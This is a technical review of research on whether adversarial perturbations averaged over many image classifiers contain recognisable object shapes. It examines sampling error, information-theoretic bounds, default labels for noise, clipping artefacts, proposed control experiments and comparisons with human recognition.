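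The single-model row for CIFAR-10 gives the mean for DenseNet-40, DIA-ResNet-164, PyramidNet-110 and ResNet-56. ResNet-56 also produced the single-model perturbations, so it is not a held-out classifier for that row. An attack designed to lower ResNet-56's score for the correct class could make ResNet-56 unusually bad at labelling the resulting pictures, or unusually good after the inversion. But even if ResNet-56 got every picture wrong, the other three networks would average only 12% for BIM and 13.3% for CW and DeepFool. The gaps for BIM and CW would still be large, though the gap for DeepFool would shrink.

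The number of images is also unclear. Menn and colleagues say that for CIFAR-10 and MNIST they took the first ten images from each of the ten classes, which "resulted in 200 distinct images". That makes 100 images per dataset, so the figure of 200 is correct only if it covers both. The MNIST scores support this reading. With 200 images, scores move in steps of half a percentage point, as the 5.5% and 4.5% on ImageNet show. All six MNIST scores are whole numbers, which would happen by chance only about once in 64 times with 200 images, unless the researchers rounded them. Each of the smaller datasets probably had 100 images.

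### Sampling error

A score from a limited set of images is an estimate of the score that a much larger set would give. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives these 95% ranges:

| Score | Pictures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet BIM, averaged, 56% | 200 | 49–63% |
| ImageNet CW or DeepFool, averaged, 38% | 200 | 32–45% |
| ImageNet BIM, single-model, 5.5% | 200 | 3–10% |
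| MNIST BIM, single-model, 18% | 100 | 12–27% |
| MNIST DeepFool, single-model, 17% | 100 | 11–26% |
| MNIST CW, single-model, 46% | 100 | 37–56% |
| MNIST CW, averaged, 44% | 100 | 35–54% |

The effect of averaging on ImageNet is too large to be luck, since the intervals are far apart. On MNIST, the single-model scores for BIM and DeepFool are modestly above 10%, and the two CW scores are indistinguishable. The difference between 56% for BIM and 38% for CW on ImageNet is also too large to be luck. Both scores come from the same 200 photographs, so comparing them picture by picture would measure the difference more precisely than using two separate intervals.

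These intervals apply to new images from the same classes. They don't cover new classes, because the 200 ImageNet pictures come from only 20 classes, with ten pictures each, and pictures of one class probably succeed or fail together. A lemon, for example, has a simple outline and a strong colour, while a broom is thin and appears in many positions. If class scores had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an interval for a new draw of similar classes would run from about 42% to 70%. The 30 is only an illustration, since Menn and colleagues don't report ImageNet scores by class.

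### From a score to an amount of information

Information theory gives a minimum for the class information that a score of 56% implies. If $k$ classes are equally likely, the uncertainty about the class, or entropy, is $\log_2 k$ bits, which is 4.32 bits for 20 classes. The information in the classifier's answer is the amount by which the answer reduces this uncertainty.

Let $Y$ be the true class, $\hat{Y}$ the classifier's answer and $p_e$ the share of wrong answers. Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty that can remain once the answer is known:

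$$H(Y \mid \hat{Y}) \le h(p_e) + p_e \log_2(k-1), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A short proof in *Quantum information theory* introduces a variable $E$ that is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. Someone who has seen the answer can find the true class in two stages. They first learn $E$, which takes at most $h(p_e)$ bits. The second stage is needed only when the answer is wrong, which happens a share $p_e$ of the time. The true class is then one of the other $k-1$, and identifying it takes at most $\log_2(k-1)$ bits. Adding the two stages, with the second weighted by $p_e$, gives the right-hand side.

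Subtracting the remaining uncertainty from the initial $\log_2 k$ turns this into a lower bound on information, a form that appears in *An Extended Fano's Inequality for the Finite Blocklength Coding* (2013):

$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) \ge \log_2 k - h(p_e) - p_e\log_2(k-1).$$

With $k = 20$ and $p_e = 0.44$,

$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) \ge 4.32 - 0.99 - 1.87 = 1.46 \text{ bits}.$$

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) uses a simpler and slightly weaker version of the inequality, which replaces $h(p_e)$ with its maximum of 1 bit and $k-1$ with $k$. This version gives 1.42 bits.

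The bound on the class information in the classifier's answer also applies to the picture, because the answer depends on the class only through the picture and so cannot contain more class information than the picture does. *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning* (2022) uses the same step for any guess based on a noisy observation. An averaged BIM perturbation of these photographs therefore contains at least about 1.46 of the 4.32 bits needed to identify the class. Sampling error makes this figure uncertain, and scores of 49% and 63% would give 1.16 and 1.80 bits.

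Converting the scores to bits puts results from different lists on one scale. The 63% for BIM on CIFAR-10 implies only about 1.20 bits, less than the 56% on ImageNet does, because picking one of ten classes is easier. The 38% scores on ImageNet imply at least 0.73 bits.

The true amount of information could be much larger than the bound. Fano's inequality assumes the worst case, in which wrong answers are spread evenly over the remaining classes and carry no further information. If VGG-16 mistook ambulances only for cabs, its errors would also be informative. A classifier that swapped the classes in pairs would score 0% and still reveal the class completely. So the single-model scores near 5%, which give a bound of roughly zero, are compatible with any amount of information in the perturbation.

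The full table of true classes against answers would capture the informative errors, but with 20 classes it has 400 cells, and 200 pictures are too few to calculate the information from it directly. Even if the answers were random and spread evenly over the classes, chance patterns would push the estimate well over one bit. The bound from the overall score avoids this overestimate.

The number of bits also doesn't identify the kind of information. The same 1.46 bits could come from an outline, a colour, or a texture that means nothing to people. Menn and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain features "crucial for classifying the original images". Their scores show that the features are enough for VGG-16 to find the right class about half the time, but not that they are crucial for classifying the photographs. VGG-16 could pick up a weak cue in a rescaled perturbation that it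 hardly uses in a photograph, where better cues are available.

### Default answers

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Golan and colleagues (2026) point out that training rewards image classifiers for telling classes apart, but not for telling objects from arbitrary non-objects. That training doesn't determine which label a classifier should give to noise.

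In practice the label is often the same one every time. Besides the CIFAR-10 networks that labelled noise "cat" or "bird", Menn and Lee tested the four held-out ImageNet networks, using 1,000 pictures of noise:

| Network | Most frequent label for noise | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BN-Inception | chain mail | 99.3% |
| VGG-16 | doormat | 98.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | prayer rug | 93.6% |
| ResNet-50 | window screen | 78.8% |

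All four labels are for things with grids or other simple repeated shapes. Menn and Lee suggest that networks default to such classes when a picture contains nothing more specific.

Other researchers have found the same behaviour. In *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020), a CIFAR-10 network labelled nearly all random noise "bird", and a network trained only on cats and dogs labelled all of it "cat". Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, gave a million noise images to an MNIST network, which labelled most of them "8". They also gave a million noise patterns with some image-like structure to several ImageNet networks. ResNet-152 left 564 of the 1,000 classes unused, and two other networks put all million patterns into a single class. (These patterns were much smaller than the images the networks had learned from, which may have made the effect stronger.)

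Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) propose a mechanism in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants, called biases. They found that unfamiliar inputs match the weights poorly, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The biases then dominate, and the network gives nearly the same output whatever the input was. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the same drift and warns that people are less likely to suspect a plausible constant output than a wild one.

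In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the constant output was close to the share of each class in the training data. For CIFAR-10 that would mean about 10% for every class. A network with such an output could still always answer "cat", because the label depends only on which probability is largest. If "cat" got 12% and the other nine classes just under 10% each, the label would be "cat" every time. A small lead like this could also explain why the labels that Geirhos and colleagues' networks favoured under heavy noise did not match the class frequencies in the training data. The probabilities behind Menn and Lee's noise labels would show whether this explanation fits their results, since it could not account for a network that labelled noise "doormat" with 99% confidence.

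Default answers leave the average score of a balanced set at chance, but they can greatly inflate the score for a single class. Suppose a classifier recognises a share $q$ of the pictures in every class and labels all the rest "cat". Its overall score is

$$R = q + \frac{1-q}{k}.$$

For an overall score of 21% on ten classes, $q$ is about 12%, so the classifier would score 100% on cats and 12% on each of the other nine classes. A reader who saw only the cats would think the perturbations were perfectly recognisable. For the 56% score on ImageNet, $q$ is about 54%, so default answers would add very little to the overall score.

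Counting false alarms as well as hits solves this problem for single classes. In this example, the classifier also labels 88% of the non-cats "cat", so its perfect score on cats is little evidence that it can recognise them.

The noise test doesn't show which class VGG-16 defaults to in the scoring, because "doormat" is not one of the 20 candidates. For a noisy picture, VGG-16 would pick whichever candidate has the highest output, which could be "broom" every time or a mixture of classes. The default evidently depends on the list of candidates and the kind of noise. When Geirhos and colleagues restricted VGG-16 to 16 categories and added strong noise to photographs, it labelled 62.5% of them "dog". The single-model scores on ImageNet could also come from such a default. With ten pictures per class, giving the same answer every time scores exactly 5.0%, the same as the expected score for random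 guessing.

### Baselines for a careful test

As a simple check for default answers, Geirhos and colleagues reported the entropy of a network's answers. With 16 categories, it is 4 bits if the network uses them all equally often and zero if it always gives the same answer. For ImageNet's 20 candidates, the maximum would be 4.32 bits. Answer entropy also caps the class information in the answers, so a classifier that always gives the same answer conveys none. Reporting it beside each score would show whether the single-model results come from varied guesses or one repeated label. A full table of true classes against answers would show more, including which classes contribute most to the average score.

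Noise pictures should go through the same steps as the perturbations, including the halving and the restriction to 20 candidates. Menn and Lee matched their noise to the dataset's mean and variance but drew every pixel independently. Averaged perturbations are smoother than that, and a classifier might favour different classes when pictures are smooth. A better control would keep the amount of variation at every spatial scale in each averaged perturbation but scramble its location, preserving the mix of coarse and fine texture while removing the outline. If VGG-16 still scored well above 5% on these pictures, texture or colour would be enough to identify the class.

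A second control is to leave out the inversion, which needs no new computation and produces a negative of each picture with the same outline and contrast. If the score stayed at 56%, VGG-16 would be responding to outlines regardless of light and dark. A sharp drop would confirm that the direction of the change matters, as the masking account predicts.

The scores should also be compared with a ceiling, measured by putting the 200 unaltered photographs through the same rescaling and dimming and scoring them with the same 20 candidates. This would show how high a score could go when the object is certainly there. VGG-16 labelled 79.0% of these photographs correctly in the attack-strength test, but they had not been rescaled or dimmed. A score of 56% would be near the ceiling if the ceiling were 65%, but well below it if the ceiling were 95%.

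Finally, the ImageNet scores come only from VGG-16, although Menn and colleagues had set aside three more networks and used them to measure attack strength. They didn't use DenseNet-121 or BN-Inception to compute any of the perturbations, so scores from these two networks would show whether 56% is typical or specific to VGG-16. ResNet-50 could serve as a held-out classifier for the averaged perturbations but not for the single-model ones, because they used it to compute those. All of these networks should use the same halving factor, or each should have its own, chosen on separate images. Otherwise, a value that suits VGG-16 could make the other networks look worse than they are.

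## Whether the recognised shape comes from the networks or from the input image

An attack computes a perturbation from a photograph, so the photograph's outlines could end up in the perturbation regardless of what the networks have learned. VGG-16 would then label a shark perturbation "shark" because it contains a faint copy of the photograph, and the score would provide no information about the features that the 270 source models use. Menn and colleagues treat the recognised shape as evidence about those features, so it matters whether copying could produce it.

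Copying from the input photograph would also explain several of the other results. Every network and every attack starts from the same photograph, so copies of it would remain after averaging and would make perturbations from different attacks more similar.

Copying from the input image can't be the whole explanation, though. The photograph of the Siamese cat has no orange fur, and the handwritten "1" has no 7 in it. Adding a negative copy of the whole photograph would also be a weak attack, because it only lowers the contrast. Geirhos and colleagues found that VGG-16 still classifies photographs well at 30% contrast. The averaged BIM perturbations, however, mislead the held-out classifiers on most images, so the networks must contribute something. But the part that misleads a classifier may not be the part that people recognise. An averaged perturbation could contain both a visible copy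 of the shark and a learned pattern that nobody notices.

### The leak through clipping

Many attacks clip the altered image by setting pixel values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. Menn and Lee left this step out because it changes how recognisable the perturbations are. Menn and colleagues later showed this effect on a photograph of a lemon, where the clipped perturbation had brighter colours and outlines that matched the lemon more closely.

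This happens because pixel values are clipped to the range 0 to 1, so a white pixel can't get brighter and a black pixel can't get darker. Suppose the source models have learned nothing, so an attack moves each pixel value up or down by 0.02 at random. At a white pixel, clipping cancels the upward moves, so the perturbation is 0 half the time and −0.02 the other half, which averages to −0.01. At a black pixel, the average is +0.01. At a mid-grey pixel, clipping does nothing and the average is close to 0.

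Inverting and rescaling these averages then gives a positive picture. If a tenth of the pixel values are 1, a tenth are 0 and the rest are well away from both, the averaged perturbation has a standard deviation of about 0.0045. With the same rounded dataset mean (0.45) and standard deviation (0.22) as before, the white pixel becomes 0.45 + (0.01 / 0.0045) × 0.22 ≈ 0.94.

| Original value | Average after clipping | After inversion | After matching | After halving |
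|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

White areas of the input image appear light and black areas appear dark, even though the networks contributed only noise. Averaging 2,700 perturbations would reduce the noise to about 0.0004, so this copy of the image would be easy to see.

For BIM on ImageNet, clipping would leak only pixel values within 0.02 of 0 or 1. The problem is much worse on MNIST, where the limit is 0.2 and nearly all pixels are close to black or white. Clipping random perturbations of a digit would reproduce the digit almost perfectly. A small drawback of not clipping is that some altered images have values slightly outside the valid range.

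Leaving out the clipping step may not remove every leak of this kind. The original CW attack has no such step, because Carlini and Wagner write each altered value as $(\tanh w + 1)/2$, which always lies between 0 and 1. A white pixel can therefore only get darker. The One-pixel attack could leak even more. If it replaces a pixel's value instead of adding to it, and the new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average change at a pixel of value $x$ is $0.5 - x$. On average, the changes then form an exact negative of the photograph at the pixels the attack chooses. Menn and colleagues don't say whether they changed these parts of the two attacks, so their BIM results are safer evidence that the shape comes from the networks.

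### Image-like maps from random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps (another name for the sensitivity maps that SmoothGrad averages) depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down to the input, and compared the new maps with the originals. In a separate test, they trained networks to memorise shuffled training labels. These networks got more than 95% of the training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones.

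Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, studied some of the same methods in random networks, including a random version of VGG-16. The two papers found large differences between methods:

| Method | Map after the weights become random |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | changes; noise in a random VGG-16 |
| GradCAM, a coarse map from the last convolutional layer | changes |
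| Gradient multiplied by the image | outline stays visible, signs become random |
| Integrated Gradients, which also multiplies by the image | outline stays visible, signs become random |
| Guided backpropagation | almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | almost no change |
| DeconvNet | still looks like the photograph in a random VGG-16 |

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both work backwards from the class score through ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The only difference is that guided backpropagation also discards negative values on the way back, and Nie and colleagues show how this recovers the input image.

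Take a small patch $y$ of the photograph and a filter with random weights $w$, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The filter is active only when $w \cdot y > 0$, so the active filters tend to resemble the patch:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}.$$

The map adds up the active filters, each multiplied by a random weight $v$ that connects it to the class score. In the plain gradient, $v$ is negative as often as positive, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters with positive $v$, which add up to an image resembling the photograph.

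Nie and colleagues also tested an adversarial image of a panda, which a trained VGG-16 labelled "busby" (a tall fur hat). The plain gradient map was very different from the original image's map, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the methods that fail with edge detectors, which find sharp transitions in an image without any training. A person who sees the outline of a bird in a map can mistake it for an explanation of why the network answered "bird", even though an edge detector would have drawn the same outline. The weight test is still in use. In 2025, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applied it to a newer type of image network, and the paper's saliency maps changed considerably.

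### Whether the concern applies to attacks

BIM, CW and DeepFool use the true gradient, so the mechanism behind guided backpropagation does not apply to them. The saliency maps from SmoothGrad, the method closest to Menn and Lee's averaging, also changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues trained the network on shuffled labels.

But they were comparing maps from single networks. A random network's gradient can look like noise and still contain a trace of the photograph, which averaging over 2,700 perturbations could bring out. A result in Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, gives a reason to expect such a trace. For a ReLU network without biases, the score of class $i$ is

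$$s_i(x) = x \cdot \nabla s_i(x),$$

whatever the weights are. Multiplying the input by one half halves every score in such a network, so it also halves the lead of the top class over the runner-up. An attack that reduces this lead will therefore include a little fading of the image. (Networks usually subtract the dataset's mean first, so the image fades towards an average grey instead of black.)

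The size of the effect is easy to calculate for DeepFool's first step. Let $m$ be the lead of the top class over the class with the nearest boundary, and $g$ the gradient of that lead. The step is $\delta = -(m/\|g\|^2)\,g$. Because $m = x \cdot g$,

$$x \cdot \delta = -\|\delta\|^2, \qquad \cos(\delta, -x) = \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|x\|}.$$

The perturbation always slightly resembles a negative of the image, even if the network's weights are random. If the perturbation's length is 0.5% of the image's, the similarity is only 0.005, too small for anyone to see. If the rest of each perturbation is independent noise, averaging 2,700 of them makes the negative 52 times stronger relative to the noise, or about a quarter as strong as the noise. A large, simple outline might then become visible.

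This matters for the explanation of masking. In a network without biases, a faint negative of the image would weaken the network's output even if the network had learned nothing. Learning could concentrate the negative on the object by making the gradient larger there than on the background.

It's unclear how large the effect is in ordinary networks. Most have biases, which add another term to the score and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the gradient's resemblance to the image. Etmann and colleagues found that this resemblance increases as networks become harder to attack, on both MNIST and ImageNet. The gradients of ordinary networks barely resemble the image, but even a faint resemblance could add up over thousands of perturbations.

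Convolution can also make image edges appear in a true gradient. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random 3 by 3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. In a uniform patch of sky, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At the edge of a bird, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, so the gradient changes too. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

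Menn and Lee noticed halos around the edges of objects in many of their averaged perturbations and could not identify the cause. The halos might come from this effect, or from attacks that brighten the area around a dark object to reduce its contrast, which would fit the masking account.

### Perturbing only the object

To find out which part of the perturbation lowers the classifiers' accuracy, Menn and colleagues split each averaged perturbation into an object part and a background part, using hand-marked outlines from the ImageNet-S dataset. They set every value in one part to plus or minus 0.02, added only that part to the photograph, and measured the accuracy of the four held-out classifiers.

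| What they perturbed | Accuracy, averaging with added noise | Accuracy, averaging without added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Object only | 32.2–37.0% | 32.9–39.2% |
| Background only | 60.6–69.0% | 65.0–69.8% |

The ranges cover BIM, CW and DeepFool. The objects take up about 45% of the image, an object-to-background area ratio of 0.83. Since every changed value has the same size, the object part of the perturbation is also slightly smaller in the $L_2$ norm, but it does far more damage than the background part.

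Making the background perturbations stronger hardly lowers accuracy any further. In the version without added noise, increasing their size from 0.02 to 0.1 left accuracy at 61.4% to 66.9%, while object perturbations lowered it to as little as 11.3%.

These results show that the attack works mainly through the object. The particular pattern also matters, because random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Menn and colleagues go further and conclude that recognisable features are critical to the attack. Their conclusion relies on counting everything inside the outline as a recognisable feature, which they do because the term is hard to define precisely.

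That definition assumes the point in dispute. A shark's outline contains its fin and tail, but also thousands of pixels of skin, where a perturbation could add a fine texture that means nothing to people. A classifier trained on labelled photographs gets much of its evidence from the object, so that texture could disrupt its classification just as much as a visible negative of the fin.

The experiment also can't show whether the pattern came from the networks or from the photograph. The four held-out classifiers have learned to recognise sharks and teapots, so changes to the object would probably affect them most wherever the pattern came from.

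Menn and Lee had earlier tried to isolate the visible part differently, by setting the weaker values in each averaged perturbation to zero. The remaining values still misled the classifiers, and ResNet-50 labelled a wallet "mailbag". Removing the weaker values eliminates faint background noise, but the strong values that remain are not necessarily part of a recognisable shape.

A better test would keep the region and strength the same and change only the shape. One way is to cut the object part into small tiles and shuffle them within the outline, which would preserve fine texture but destroy the fin. Another is to blur the object part until only the coarse shape remains, scale that shape and the fine detail removed by the blur to the same strength, and compare their effects. If the coarse shape accounted for most of the effect, the case for recognisable features would be much stronger.

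### Controls for the origin of the shape

Three controls would help to determine whether the recognised shapes are copied from the input image or come from features the networks learned. Each should use the same 200 photographs, rescaling and 20 candidate classes as the original test.

| Control | If the shape comes from learned features | If the shape comes from the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Source networks with random weights | score near 5% | score near 56% |
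| Source networks trained on shuffled labels | score near 5% | score near 56% |
| Edge maps with the same contrast as the perturbations | score could be well below 56% | score near or above 56%, if the copy is mainly edges |

The 56% figure is for BIM, and the other attacks would need their own comparisons. If random networks had an intermediate score, such as 20%, copying could explain some of the original result but not most of it.

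In the random-weights control, the attack should lower the score of the class each random network predicts, rather than the score of the true class. Random networks usually predict the wrong class, so if the attack lowers the true class's score, some networks will contribute a faint negative of the photograph and others a faint positive, and the two will cancel in the average. Using the predicted class is closer to the original experiment, where the trained networks mostly agreed with the true label. Untrained networks also tend to have biases of zero, so their perturbations may copy the photograph more than those of trained networks do.

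The second control has to shuffle the labels image by image. Swapping whole classes, so that every cat is labelled "dog", would leave the networks with the same features under different names. Networks that memorise shuffled labels still learn from real photographs and may pick up general filters for edges and textures. If the shape appeared with these networks but not with random ones, it would come from learning about images in general rather than from learning what a shark looks like. Memorising ImageNet's labels 270 times would take a lot of compute, but doing the same with CIFAR-10 would be manageable.

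Edge maps require no source networks, so their score shows how well VGG-16 can classify a photograph from its outline alone. A score of 10% would make it unlikely that copied edges produced the original 56%, while 60% would show only that they could have. Comparing each averaged perturbation directly with the edges and the negative of its photograph would help determine whether they did. The comparison should keep the signs, because the maps that multiply the gradient by the image show that an outline can stay visible after its signs have become random.

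No published study appears to have run these controls on averaged perturbations. The closest work on random weights is *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022), which measured the angle between the perturbations that two networks produce for the same image. Before training, the angle was nearly 90 degrees, about what unrelated patterns would give.

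This rules out a strong shared copy but not a faint one. If two perturbations each have a similarity of $a$ to the negative of the photograph and are otherwise unrelated, their similarity to each other is about $a^2$. The angle between them would be about 85 degrees with $a = 0.3$, which is noticeably below 90, but 89.4 degrees with $a = 0.1$, which looks like chance. Yet averaging 2,700 perturbations with $a = 0.1$ would make the copy about five times as strong as the noise.

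BenShmuel also found that networks start to agree very early in training. In one experiment, two networks trained on different images to tell cats from dogs. The angle fell below 40 degrees after a single training step on 128 images, while both were still at 50% accuracy. So a pattern that many networks share need not reflect anything useful they have learned about cats or dogs. Adding networks from the first few steps of training to the controls would show whether the recognisable shape appears this early or only once accuracy improves.

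The closest result on shuffled labels is in *Multi-attacks* (2023), which studies single perturbations that change the labels of many images at once. A ResNet-50 trained on shuffled CIFAR-10 labels was easier to attack this way than one trained on the real labels. The experiment measured only the success of the attacks, not what the perturbations looked like.

Starting with random weights would take the least computation, since the networks need no training. Without added noise, the control would take 54,000 runs of BIM, one for each of the 200 photographs on each of 270 random networks. Menn and colleagues have already shown that the shapes are visible in averages over 270 trained networks.

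## How the scores compare with what people recognise

In a study by Menn and colleagues, people who were asked to label rescaled pictures of the averaged BIM perturbations chose the right class 80.7% of the time, compared with 56% for VGG-16. The researchers didn't show people any other kind of perturbation, so most of the evidence that a classifier can stand in for a human observer comes from experiments on other artificial images.

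### The human test

Twelve people labelled each of the four sets of 50 pictures, choosing from the same 20 classes as VGG-16. In each set, the researchers dropped the most and least accurate people and averaged the accuracy of the other ten. The 80.7% is therefore an average over 2,000 judgements by 40 people.

Dropping the best and worst scores in each set protects the average from somebody who clicks at random, but it also hides how much people differ. It can't have changed the average much. In each set, the best score was at least as high as the average of the middle ten and the worst was no higher, so the average over all 48 people must lie between 74.0% and 82.3%, whatever the dropped scores were.

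The result shows that the pictures hold more class information than VGG-16's score guarantees. With 20 classes, Fano's inequality gives at least 2.8 bits for a score of 80.7%, compared with at least 1.46 bits for a score of 56%.

Menn and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the domain shift between photographs and perturbations. People don't normally see perturbations either, but they generally cope better with degraded images than classifiers do. VGG-16 also received the pictures at half the brightness and contrast of the versions people saw. This should have narrowed the gap, since the researchers chose that setting to help the classifier. They don't report how well people label the original photographs with these 20 options, so it is unclear how far 80.7% is from the best possible human score.

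The list of options makes the task easier for people as well as for the classifier. Someone who sees only a yellow oval can pick "lemon" because nothing else on the list fits. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used a similar task with 16 options and warn that people can beat chance even on severely distorted images. But someone who could only narrow each picture down to two classes and then guessed would score 50%, well below the 80.7% that people scored here. In most cases, people must have been able to single out one class, though they might have found it harder to name the object without a list.

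### One condition out of six

The human test gives only one pair of numbers, 56% for VGG-16 and 80.7% for people, and many different relationships would fit it. People might always score about 25 percentage points higher than VGG-16, or they might always score about 1.44 times as high. These two rules give quite different predictions for the conditions that people didn't label:

| Perturbation | VGG-16 | People, if 25 points higher | People, if 1.44 times as high |
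|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, averaged | 56% | 81% | 81% |
| CW or DeepFool, averaged | 38% | 63% | 55% |
| BIM, single-model | 5.5% | 30% | 8% |

The last row matters most. If people scored 30% on single-model perturbations, ordinary adversarial perturbations would contain recognisable content that VGG-16 completely fails to detect. A score of 8% would mean that people can barely detect the content either.

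Perturbations made with a single ImageNet model look like noise to people, but this is an informal observation, and people can guess the class of an image more accurately than chance even when they would describe it as noise. Feather and colleagues looked at examples themselves before each of their experiments. They found that this revealed the largest effects but couldn't reliably predict every result, because natural images vary too much.

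VGG-16 is also likely to do worst, relative to people, when the noise is strong. Geirhos and colleagues ran contrast and noise experiments on both people and networks. They found that people were more robust to added noise, and that the errors of people and networks became less alike as the signal weakened. A single-model perturbation has a weak signal and strong noise.

Although VGG-16 scored lower than people did, classifiers can also score higher than people. The CIFAR-10 networks did so on the cat perturbations, which people could hardly recognise.

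The averages don't show whether people and VGG-16 recognised the same pictures, either. Suppose that a typical person labelled 161 of the 200 pictures correctly and VGG-16 labelled 112 correctly, in line with their scores. If all 112 were among the 161, a correct answer from VGG-16 would be a reliable sign that the person recognised the picture too. But the overlap could be as small as 73 pictures. VGG-16 would then have correctly labelled all 39 pictures that the person missed, and its correct answers would be a misleading sign of what the person recognised.

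### Metamers and recognition by other networks

The strongest indirect evidence for using held-out classifiers comes from model metamers. A model metamer is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image, though the two may look nothing alike. Feather and colleagues used metamers to find out which differences between images a network ignores, and whether people ignore them too.

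To make one, they measured a network's activations $A$ for a photograph at one chosen stage of processing. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels over 24,000 steps to minimise

$$\frac{\|A - A'\|}{\|A\|},$$

where $A'$ is the activations for the synthetic image. Every later stage of the network depends only on the stage they matched, so the network treats the two images as nearly identical from there on. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of random pairs of images, and if the network gave both images the same label.

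The image experiments started with 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle and clock. Online participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern for another 300 milliseconds, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer, so nobody could recognise a distorted picture from having seen a clearer version. Most of the twelve image experiments had about 20 participants.

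Metamers from the early stages of the networks closely resemble the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell with each later stage. For ordinary networks, it was close to chance (6.25%) at the last stages, where many metamers look like noise. The network that produced each metamer still recognised it as well as it recognised the original photograph, so a network's recognition of its own metamers doesn't show whether people can recognise them.

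Other networks were a much better guide to what people recognise. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on all the other networks (28 for a standard ResNet-50) and averaged their accuracy. The other networks generally failed to recognise the ResNet-50's late-stage metamers, just as people did. Average human accuracy correlated strongly with the average accuracy of the other networks across 219 stages of image networks. The same was true across 144 stages of speech networks, where people and networks had to identify a spoken word from a list of nearly 800.

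This supports keeping the judge separate from the source models. It gives weaker support for using VGG-16's score as a substitute for human answers, because the correlation compares averages over many pictures with averages over many networks. VGG-16 is one network, and a strong correlation for the average of 28 networks doesn't show that each network's scores correlate equally well with human answers. It also doesn't show that the networks get the same pictures right as people do.

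The wide range of the pictures probably strengthens the correlation too. Nearly every observer can recognise a metamer that is almost a copy of the photograph, and hardly any can recognise one that is almost noise. Many pictures of both kinds would produce a strong correlation even if people and networks often disagreed about the ones in between. Averaged perturbations score from 38% to 81%, which puts them in that middle range.

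Feather and colleagues conclude that metamers become unrecognisable to people largely because each network ignores differences that other networks and people do not. A held-out network is good at detecting such quirks because it doesn't share them. But averaging perturbations over 270 networks already removes most of what is peculiar to any one of them. Any remaining pattern that people can't see will be one that many networks share, and a held-out network may well respond to it in the same way. The metamer result is therefore most reassuring about the quirks of individual networks, which averaging has already reduced.

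People and classifiers can have the same near-chance accuracy on unrecognisable pictures while answering very differently. The researchers found no reliable pattern in people's answers for metamers from the late stages of standard networks, whereas classifiers often give noise a single default label.

Feather's team suggest using other networks to screen for metamers that people are unlikely to recognise, which would make it easier to evaluate new networks. This is a more modest use than the one in the perturbation experiments, because screening only has to find pictures worth showing to people, whose labels then reveal its mistakes.

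### Which networks agree with people

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) compared people with individual networks rather than with an average over many. Its method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, searches for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image but still activate a chosen unit in the network. A "cup" unit in the last layer, for example, might respond just as strongly to a cup with a different texture or seen from a different angle.

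The search uses an image generator that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly changes the numbers and keeps those whose pictures best meet both goals. The researchers can measure the difference from the reference image in its pixels, or at a middle or late stage of the network being tested, and each choice gives a different kind of picture. They ran the search on a standard ResNet-50 and on a robust one, which was trained on adversarial examples so that small perturbations change its outputs less.

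Combining two networks with three stages gave six types of picture. Two more types, one for each network, were images that excite a class unit as strongly as possible, and the ninth was ordinary photographs. The experiment covered 12 ImageNet classes, including goldfish, candle and soccer ball.

Twenty-five people each classified 540 pictures, 60 of each type. They saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, then a short blank, then a mask of random pixels for 200 milliseconds. They had to choose one of 12 classes, so chance accuracy was 8.3%. Twelve networks classified 1,080 pictures, including these 540. The networks were standard and robust versions of six architectures: ResNet-18, VGG-16 with batch normalisation, Wide-ResNet-50-2, DenseNet-161, ResNeXt-50 and ShuffleNet.

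People recognised the robust network's pictures much more often than the standard network's. For the robust network, pictures were easiest to recognise when the search measured differences in pixels and hardest when it measured them at the late stage. For the standard network, the late-stage pictures were the easiest. People recognised the images that most activated the robust network's class units about as well as they recognised photographs, but they recognised the standard network's equivalents poorly.

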